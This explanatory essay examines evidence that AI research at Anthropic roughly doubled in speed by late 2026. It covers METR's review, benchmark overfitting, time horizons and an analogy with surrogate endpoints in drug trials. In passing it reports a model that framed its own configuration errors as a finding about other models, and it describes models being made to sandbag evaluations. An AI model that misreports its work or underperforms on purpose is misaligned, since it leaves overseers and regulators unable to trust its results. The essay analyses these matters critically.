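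METR examined a later period and had much better data. Anthropic invited it to review internal records from August 12 to October 29, 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the METR team was equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training such as computing power used, staffing figures and staff surveys. It did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline its requests.

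Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies let it use their models for free.

The main analysis compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The results depended heavily on the method:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
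|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other labs included | 1.4 times |
| METR team's overall judgement | About 2 times |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This range quantifies Lewis's objection. Every alternative gives an estimate above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

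In reaching its overall judgement, METR also used evidence it could not publish. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team agreed on a doubling, but METR said it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including the newer internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and rules out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. The public models alone left that possibility open. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that wishful thinking shaped the analysis.

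METR named several things that could inflate the figure. Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to benchmarks, and their gains may not extend to messier work. Anthropic's scores had also risen comparatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the ratio of the new rate to the old one larger. An index that now rises 24 points a year has accelerated by a factor of 2 if it used to rise 12 points a year, but only 1.5 if it used to rise 16. That slower earlier rise may be why including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

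The arrival of reasoning models could have a similar effect, because it fell within METR's earlier period. If progress ran at a rate of 1 for the first half of that period and 2.5 for the second, the average would be 1.75, and continuing at 2.5 would look like an acceleration by a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by using the fastest sustained rate as its baseline.

### How much of the increase is due to AI

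METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It called this estimate subjective and very uncertain.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI is multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). This fits Anthropic's threshold as Cotra summarizes it, because total progress has doubled and most of the increase plausibly comes from AI, but it would fall short if the threshold required AI alone to double the pace.

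The timing makes it harder to attribute the acceleration to AI. The slope of the AECI trend changed in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes mattered a great deal. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. For AI to explain most of the acceleration a year later, its contribution must have grown while the others shrank. That could well have happened, but the trend would look the same if it hadn't.

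Anthropic's staff also disagreed on the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasoning on this point, so readers can't check it. The company also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks and, overall, most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

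Anthropic's reason is credible, since describing what makes research faster would help its competitors. But as a result, the public has to take the 80% largely on trust, while it can examine the estimate of 1.9 in some detail.

### What Anthropic told the public and investors

In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

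Anthropic's position then changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | The central estimate is just below 2, and exceeding 2 is plausible |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
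| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the public August position at the time. METR later made the private version known and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

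Anthropic's private estimate was below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But an interval as wide as METR's cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic's public wording did not mention that the company might already have passed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

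In its November 10 statement, Anthropic told investors that it had based the determination on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that this is compatible with the previous day's system card, which concerned a single model. The policy also allows it. Because the announcement relied on a forecast and not a new measurement, it is not independent confirmation of METR's result.

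### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argued that a doubling would imply that AI was speeding up the researchers' work by much more than a factor of two, perhaps by ten. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three stages.

The first separates computing power from ideas. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add:

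growth in capability = growth in compute + growth in efficiency

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any increase in the total growth rate has to come from efficiency. Doubling the total rate then requires efficiency to grow 2 + c/e times as fast as before, where c and e are the old growth rates of compute and efficiency. This factor is 2.5 if compute grew half as fast as efficiency, and 3 if they grew equally fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

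Next, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments are equally important to finding better algorithms:

rate of discovery = constant × √labour × √experiment compute

With the same experiment compute, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more labour, which is how Cotra arrives at a factor of roughly ten. Each researcher would have to work as if they had ten days for every one that passes, which is worth more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten.

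The second stage matters most. If efficiency must grow 2.5 times as fast, equal weights for labour and experiment compute imply about six times the labour. The figure drops to less than four if labour has a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, and rises to about 21 if those weights are reversed. Nobody has measured the weights well enough to choose between these options, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

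Other evidence is compatible with a tenfold speedup but doesn't establish it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times, but METR gave these polls little weight. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with that analysis.

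Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. A single change in slope can't show whether progress will keep accelerating or continue at its new rate.

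If doubling progress requires roughly ten times as much labour, evidence that AI makes researchers only two or three times as productive would count against the doubling, or against AI as its main cause. Direct measurements of AI's effect on real work are therefore a useful check on the benchmark trend.

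## Whether benchmark gains show up in real work

Studies of real work can contradict a benchmark on how capable AI models are or on how fast they are improving. If half of every model's correct answers were useless in practice, the benchmark would overstate what each model can do but still give the right growth rate. That error would not undermine a claim that progress has doubled in speed. Most studies so far have measured ability at one point in time, so they test only indirectly whether progress has sped up.

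### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took about 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

Those models are long out of date, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes later data suggesting that recent models speed developers up materially. But METR no longer trusts this kind of trial to measure the size of the speedup, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer holds back every task that AI would speed up, the trial will find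 no effect, even though AI would cut the total time by a quarter.

Many developers also now run several AI agents at once. A developer who used to finish one task an hour might start four together and finish them all in two hours. Each task has taken twice as long, so a trial that times each task would record a slowdown, but the developer's output has doubled.

Both problems probably make the measured speedup too small, and they get worse as AI gets more useful. Companies running confirmatory trials of drugs already on sale have the same difficulty. METR is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' logs.

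### Passing a test and satisfying a person

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. A model solves a task if its code change passes the project's automated tests. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. They rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

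That is a large gap, but maintainers reject human contributions too, and a round of corrections can often fix code that breaks a convention. The benchmark would exaggerate the rate of progress only if maintainers would accept a smaller share of passing changes from newer models than from older ones. If they would accept half from both, a doubled pass rate still means twice as many acceptable changes. The share might fall if companies trained models to satisfy tests at the expense of clean code.

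The standard used to judge AI's work also makes a big difference outside programming. Fortune (2026) reports an MIT study that graded the work on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager could use it without edits. In late 2025, models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior" quality, never exceeded 50%, however much time they had.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

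This is good evidence that the gains extend beyond benchmarks with automatic scoring. It is less useful for measuring how fast the models are improving, because some of the rise in the best score, from six projects to 38, came from better software for connecting the models to tools. Few of the projects resemble AI research.

### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, has also tested models on the work its employees do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standards they would use for a colleague, broken down into a list of requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

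Epoch would still reject or send back work that meets 65% of the requirements, and the missing 35% may be the hardest part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Planning and interpreting experiments is a large part of AI research, and a researcher who trusted this result would have lost time.

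Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a reason for caution about studies that use AI graders.

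So two models with nearly the same index score can differ a lot in how useful they are to one employer. The index may still predict usefulness well across a wide range of models, since one pair can't show whether it does. The 17-point gap is also uncertain, because it amounts to less than two tasks' worth of requirements if the November test had about as many tasks as the October one.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task understates what models can do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look out of reach. A running count of the tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would be a better measure of progress.

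### Overfitting and saturation

Hong and colleagues compare some AI training to a school teaching its students to pass the SAT. A company may train a model on tasks very similar to those in a benchmark, or the benchmark's answers may leak into the training data. The score then rises more than the model's general ability. This overfitting is one way Goodhart's law applies to AI.

Overfitting distorts the measured rate of progress only if the amount of overfitting changes over time. Suppose one model is released each year, and its real ability is 10 points higher than the last one's. If overfitting adds 5 points to every model's score, scores still rise by 10 points a year. If it adds nothing to the first two models' scores and 10 points to the third's, the yearly gain goes from 10 points to 20, and progress seems to have doubled in speed.

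Saturation has the opposite effect, making real progress look like stagnation on a nearly solved test. Both distortions can affect the same test, because a widely used test is likely to be both a training target and nearly solved, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

One check for overfitting is to try models on work that nobody designed as a test, as OpenAI has begun doing with its own research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) measured how well agents did this work, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the results. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Training concentrated on certain skills would likely produce uneven results like these, but some tasks may simply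 be harder than others.

### What time horizons can measure

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress, and saturation is a serious problem for it. METR has people and AI models attempt the same tasks and treats the time a person needs as the difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In one form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

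P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where σ is the S-shaped curve used in the ECI, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours, and the model may finish much sooner.

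The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, two hours for o3 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The original study found that it doubled every seven months. But most of the tasks used to measure the horizon took people eight hours or less, so the 12-hour estimate extends the curve beyond most of the data.

For example, suppose a model's odds of success double each time the task length is halved. On eight-hour tasks, a model with a 16-hour horizon will succeed 67% of the time and one with a 64-hour horizon 89% of the time. If the suite has ten such tasks, the models will solve about seven and nine of them, so a fourfold difference in horizon shows up as only about two more tasks solved.

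METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. Within a few months the new suite was nearly saturated as well. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on judgement than on coding. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

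This weakness matters for research acceleration because a researcher may not find out for months whether they chose the right idea to pursue. That delay makes choosing ideas hard to teach by reinforcement learning.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for people who failed a task and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which is reassuring for claims about the speed of progress. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

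*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is much more sceptical. Naam converted models' ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with horizons from internal work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of that gap probably comes from how the comparison was made. METR timed contractors, who may take longer over a job than a company's own researchers would. Also, no agent could complete some real requests, for example because necessary information is missing. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which can make its measured horizon very short.

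Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied is more of a challenge to the acceleration claim. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If people hand over messier work as agents improve, the internal horizon will understate the improvement. A company could check this by giving every new model the same sample of old requests.

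### How much faster researchers think they are

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by asking researchers how much AI helps them, but the answers can be very wrong. In the 2025 trial, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR cited earlier research on this difficulty when it criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic used the survey to argue that its model could not automate research, so the errors could have hidden a danger as easily as exaggerated one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence about what the model couldn't do.

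In polls that Cotra cites, Anthropic staff reported a speedup of about 12 times. If they overestimated by the same factor as the 2025 developers, the true speedup would be about eight times, though there is little reason to expect the same factor. Their much greater experience with AI should make them better judges, but a speedup of 12 times is harder to imagine accurately than one of 20%.

The answer also depends on which tasks people have in mind. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in 10 minutes that would have taken two hours by hand. If the chart was worth only 15 minutes of the researcher's time, they wouldn't have made it without AI, and the real gain is five minutes. But people polled on how long today's work would have taken without AI will count the full two hours, which implies a 12-fold speedup.

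### Eight times the code

The amount of code people write doesn't depend on their impressions. Kwa's estimate starts from the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge. Researchers also plan, read, discuss and interpret results. If they used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model gives

research output = constant × √code × √other work

With the other work unchanged, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher.

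Kwa found that this figure changes little if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double researchers' output of both, by freeing the half of their time that coding used to take. But they produced eight times as much code, so that assumption must be wrong, at least if they write only code that is worth their time.

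The calculation is more sensitive to the value of the code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 or so times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). Developers also write code they would not have bothered to write before, and some of it goes into products that bring in customers without advancing research. The table shows what the eightfold increase implies in three cases. The last column accounts for the computing power that experiments need, using a rough estimate Kwa cites that gives researchers' labour a weight of 0.55.

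| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Output per researcher | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| As concise and useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times the output per researcher, though others at METR think a single measurement can't support such a firm conclusion. This is well below Cotra's tenfold speedup. Taken alone, it suggests either that Anthropic's progress has not doubled or that Cotra's model overestimates the labour required.

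But it covers only help with coding, and it describes the spring of 2026, whereas METR's judgement was about October. The amount of code was also growing fast, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then eight times. Wordiness in AI-written code probably doesn't explain most of that growth, since AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025.

### Proofs and software rewrites

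Some recent results are valuable in themselves, whatever they predict about other work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

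The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both that proof and a 76,000-line version.

A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, in which the input is a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. The hypothesis was that in the worst case the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. The new algorithms take time 2^o(n), so the exponent grows more slowly than n.

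Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26 with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of Anthropic's internal models had found the main algorithm on October 16 without human input.

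These results are strong evidence that the rising scores in mathematics reflect real ability, because no training data contained the answers and so overfitting can't explain them. Two companies' models also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The results are much weaker evidence about the speed of AI research. A computer can check a proof at every step, so a model can try huge numbers of ideas, using little time and computing power on each. Testing a new way of training AI models may take weeks and a lot of computing power. The public also hears about the problems AI solved, but not how many it failed to solve or what the attempts cost. And a famous proof is a single event, while estimating a rate would require a list of comparable problems, drawn up in advance, and the date on which AI solved each.

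Software rewrites are closer to what AI companies do every day. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The engineer who did most of the work, with a team in support, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

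On that estimate, GitHub finished three to seven times sooner. Like the staff in Anthropic's polls, the engineer was guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. But one person could not come close to typing half a million lines in 11 days, let alone designing them, so the speedup must have been very large.

Rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do and the agent can compare the two. Companies also avoided many such projects when they were expensive, so the benefit may be smaller than the labour saved. AI research includes much similar engineering, and the rewrites make it very plausible that this part has sped up several times over. They provide little evidence about choosing what to try next. OpenAI reported in September that people still do this.

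## What the medical tests for surrogates would ask of an acceleration claim

The proofs and software rewrites show that AI can do some valuable work very quickly, but not how much research should speed up when a model's index score rises by a given amount. Regulators have the same problem with a drug that shrinks tumours, so their tests offer a way to judge acceleration claims.

Two papers have applied these ideas to AI. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses trial-level association to work out when a company such as Spotify, Schultzberg's employer, can release a change to an AI product on test scores alone. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmarks for medical chatbots as proxies for clinical outcomes and proposes testing the chatbots in stages. Neither paper is about research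 acceleration, so extending the comparison to it is an inference.

### The comparison part by part

| Part | Cancer drug | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A new drug | AI assistance for researchers |
| Surrogate | Tumour shrinkage | Growth in a capability index |
| Outcome that matters | Longer survival | A higher rate of useful AI research |
| One trial | Patients randomly assigned to the new drug or the old treatment | Researchers before and after they get a better model |
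| Confirmation | A later trial that measures survival | No agreed study |

Medical chatbots show how much a surrogate and an outcome can differ. In the study that Raman and colleagues examined most closely, AI models identified 95% of conditions from complete descriptions written by doctors. People who consulted the same kind of model in conversation identified 34%, no better than people without a chatbot.

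Raman and colleagues traced the drop step by step. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the questions, and to 64% when the exchange ran over several messages. They attributed the remaining 30 points of the drop to what people did with the answers. A better benchmark can imitate patients' messages, but only data on people's decisions can show how they use the answers. In AI research, the equivalent is whether researchers recognise a good suggestion, act on it and finish the project sooner, none of which a coding benchmark can measure.

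### Why better models doing better work isn't enough

Models with higher benchmark scores usually do better work. In medical terms this is an individual-level association, with models in place of patients. The association may exist because general ability raises both the score and the quality of the work. If so, a company that trains a model on tasks like those in the benchmarks could raise the model's score without making it much more useful for research.

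How likely this is depends on why scores on different benchmarks rise together, which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats as an open question. The scores may reflect a common factor of general ability, somewhat like IQ, or companies may be working on every tested skill at once, for instance by buying training data for each. In the second case, a higher index would be weak evidence of improvement in skills that nobody had trained or tested, such as choosing which experiment to run.

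Benchmarks can also rank models correctly when their scores are misleading. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers built a fresh test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, but their order hardly changed. A correct order is mainly what someone needs to choose a model, but a claim that progress has doubled depends on how large the gains are.

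The trial-level test treats each change as one trial. Whenever a company gives its researchers a better model, it could record how far the index rose and how much more research they completed. The index is a useful surrogate if its rise reliably predicts the increase in research across many upgrades. Schultzberg proved that a score can meet Prentice's conditions within every change and still give no information about which changes help, and that a score can also show which changes help without meeting those conditions.

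### Six invented upgrades

Suppose a company upgrades its researchers' AI model six times. Each time, it randomly assigns half its teams to the new model and half to the old one for three months, then compares how much research they complete. All these numbers are invented:

| Invented upgrade | Gain in index (points) | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4% |
| B | 4 | 2% |
| C | 5 | 10% |
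| D | 7 | 14% |
| E | 8 | 10% |
| F | 10 | 20% |

The best-fitting line is

gain in output (%) = 2 × gain in index − 2

The R² is 0.78, which would be good for a cancer surrogate. The fitted line predicts some benefit from any upgrade that raises the score by more than 1 point. But the upgrades are scattered around the line, so the 95% prediction band is wide, about 10 percentage points on either side near the middle. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest score gain for which the whole band is above zero, which here is 6.2 points. Upgrades D, E and F reach that threshold. The other three also raised output, but nobody could have predicted that with confidence from their scores.

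Without upgrade F, the R² falls to 0.59 and there is no longer a threshold, because the other five upgrades leave the slope so uncertain that the band includes zero however large the score gain. A company would need years of carefully measured upgrades to do much better, and the relationship might change in the meantime.

Passing the threshold would also predict only some increase in output. The line predicts a doubling only once the index gains 51 points, five times the largest upgrade in the data, and the whole band lies above a doubling only at about 180 points. The line isn't reliable that far beyond the data, so a company can't validate a claim of doubled research output by studying small upgrades.

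In the example, the company measured both gains exactly. In practice, measurement error can make a correlation look much weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's simulation of a customer-support system, the true R² was 0.6, but ordinary errors in the test scores and customer outcomes reduced the apparent R² to 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they know how large the errors are. Research output is very hard to measure, so a weak correlation between index scores and output might reflect poor measurement of output.

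Pooling different kinds of change can cause the opposite mistake. Schultzberg constructed two groups of changes in which the score had no predictive value within either group, yet the pooled R² was 0.81. The same could happen in AI research if upgrades to reasoning models brought large gains in both scores and output, while other upgrades brought small gains in both. The pooled data would show a strong association, but it might not help predict which of two upgrades to reasoning models would speed up research more.

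Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real headline experiments from the media site Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the number of people who clicked. The R² was 0.023. To pass, a headline's clarity rating would have had to rise by 134 points, on a scale where the largest possible gain was 100. Both measurements were fairly precise, so the failure shows that a precise score can still be a useless surrogate. It isn't evidence against coding benchmarks, since a clear headline may give people less reason to click.

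### Where the comparison is weakest

Drug trials randomise patients, whereas METR's before-and-after comparison of Anthropic had no control group, so other causes could account for part of the change. A company could run a better test by giving some teams a new model a few weeks early. But teams share code and results, so the other teams would benefit too, and the test would probably understate the effect. There are also few leading AI companies, and because they hire from each other and use similar methods, data from ten of them would be weaker evidence than ten separate drug trials.

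In another respect, the comparison undervalues benchmarks, because some benchmark tasks are real AI development work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that AI agents already write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. If an agent writes a faster kernel during a test, engineers may be able to use it the next day, without having to infer a benefit from a surrogate.

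The same paper distinguishes such improvements from a more efficient research process. A kernel that cuts the chip time needed for training by 20% lets a company do 25% more training on the same chips, but this gain happens only once. For progress to stay at twice its old speed, researchers and their agents have to keep finding improvements faster than before.

The index also rises after the research has happened, whereas tumour shrinkage is supposed to come between the drug and longer survival. AI helps researchers build a better model, the model scores higher, and it then helps with the next round. This makes the index better evidence than many medical surrogates in one way, because a lasting increase in the speed of research should eventually raise it. But extra computing power or better training data would raise it too.

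The feedback also makes confirmation harder. A drug stays the same while its confirmatory trial runs, but a two-year study of an AI model would end long after researchers had replaced it. Repeating a short study with each major model would be more useful than running one long study.

Saturation can also hide an acceleration, so a flat index is weak evidence that research hasn't sped up. A test that checks only for full automation can miss an acceleration too. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

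The largest difference may be in which results companies want. A drug company always gains from a better surrogate result. An AI company can gain from high scores too, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on one benchmark. But an AI company might prefer a lower score if a high one would bring stricter rules. The same paper describes how the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to decide which models pose systemic risks, and how developers can make a model underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging.

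The same incentive applies to reports of acceleration. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that companies could understate how much research they have automated because they fear government intervention. Anthropic's public August report may have been an understatement, as METR suggested, but that isn't evidence of a motive. A company whose honest estimate was just below a doubling could have written the same thing. Outside checks have to look for both overstatement and understatement.

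### Acting before confirmation

Under accelerated approval, a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit lets a company sell its drug. In AI, a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict acceleration would mostly be a reason for caution, such as closer monitoring or slower training. If the FDA trusts a bad surrogate, patients take a drug that doesn't work, while an AI company or government that trusts a bad index delays useful technology unnecessarily. But if the company or government waits for proof, it may learn of the acceleration too late to respond.

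Mowshowitz thinks the last danger is the most pressing and concludes from METR's estimate that time is running out, though he accepts that the estimate may be wrong or that progress may hit a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues point out that many measures of real automation lag behind events, so by the time these measures show a worrying trend, there may be less chance to intervene. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would also mean acting on a proxy. Kaplan has doubts about loss, but argues that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight as long as alignment remains uncertain.

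*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects evidence for acceleration beyond the index. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This measure is closer to the outcome than a coding score is, because choosing well is a large part of research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth is less impressive than it sounds, because the share must have started at 1% or less to grow 100-fold, and it measures how much researchers use AI rather than what they gain from it.

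Others worry more about false alarms. Chan and colleagues want much better monitoring, but they also warn that fast progress could push governments into hasty decisions, such as restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. Koyejo argues that governments need stronger evidence than developers do. A developer who misreads a benchmark wastes its own training run, while a regulator's mistake harms people who had no say in the measurement.

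A simple rule separates the points in dispute. Let p be the chance that the acceleration is real, L the harm that a precaution would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the precaution. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × L > C

If L is 20, a precaution that costs 1 is worth taking when p is above 5%. One that costs 10 is worth taking only when p is above 50%. Two people can therefore accept METR's estimate and still disagree about a pause if they disagree about the harm or the cost.

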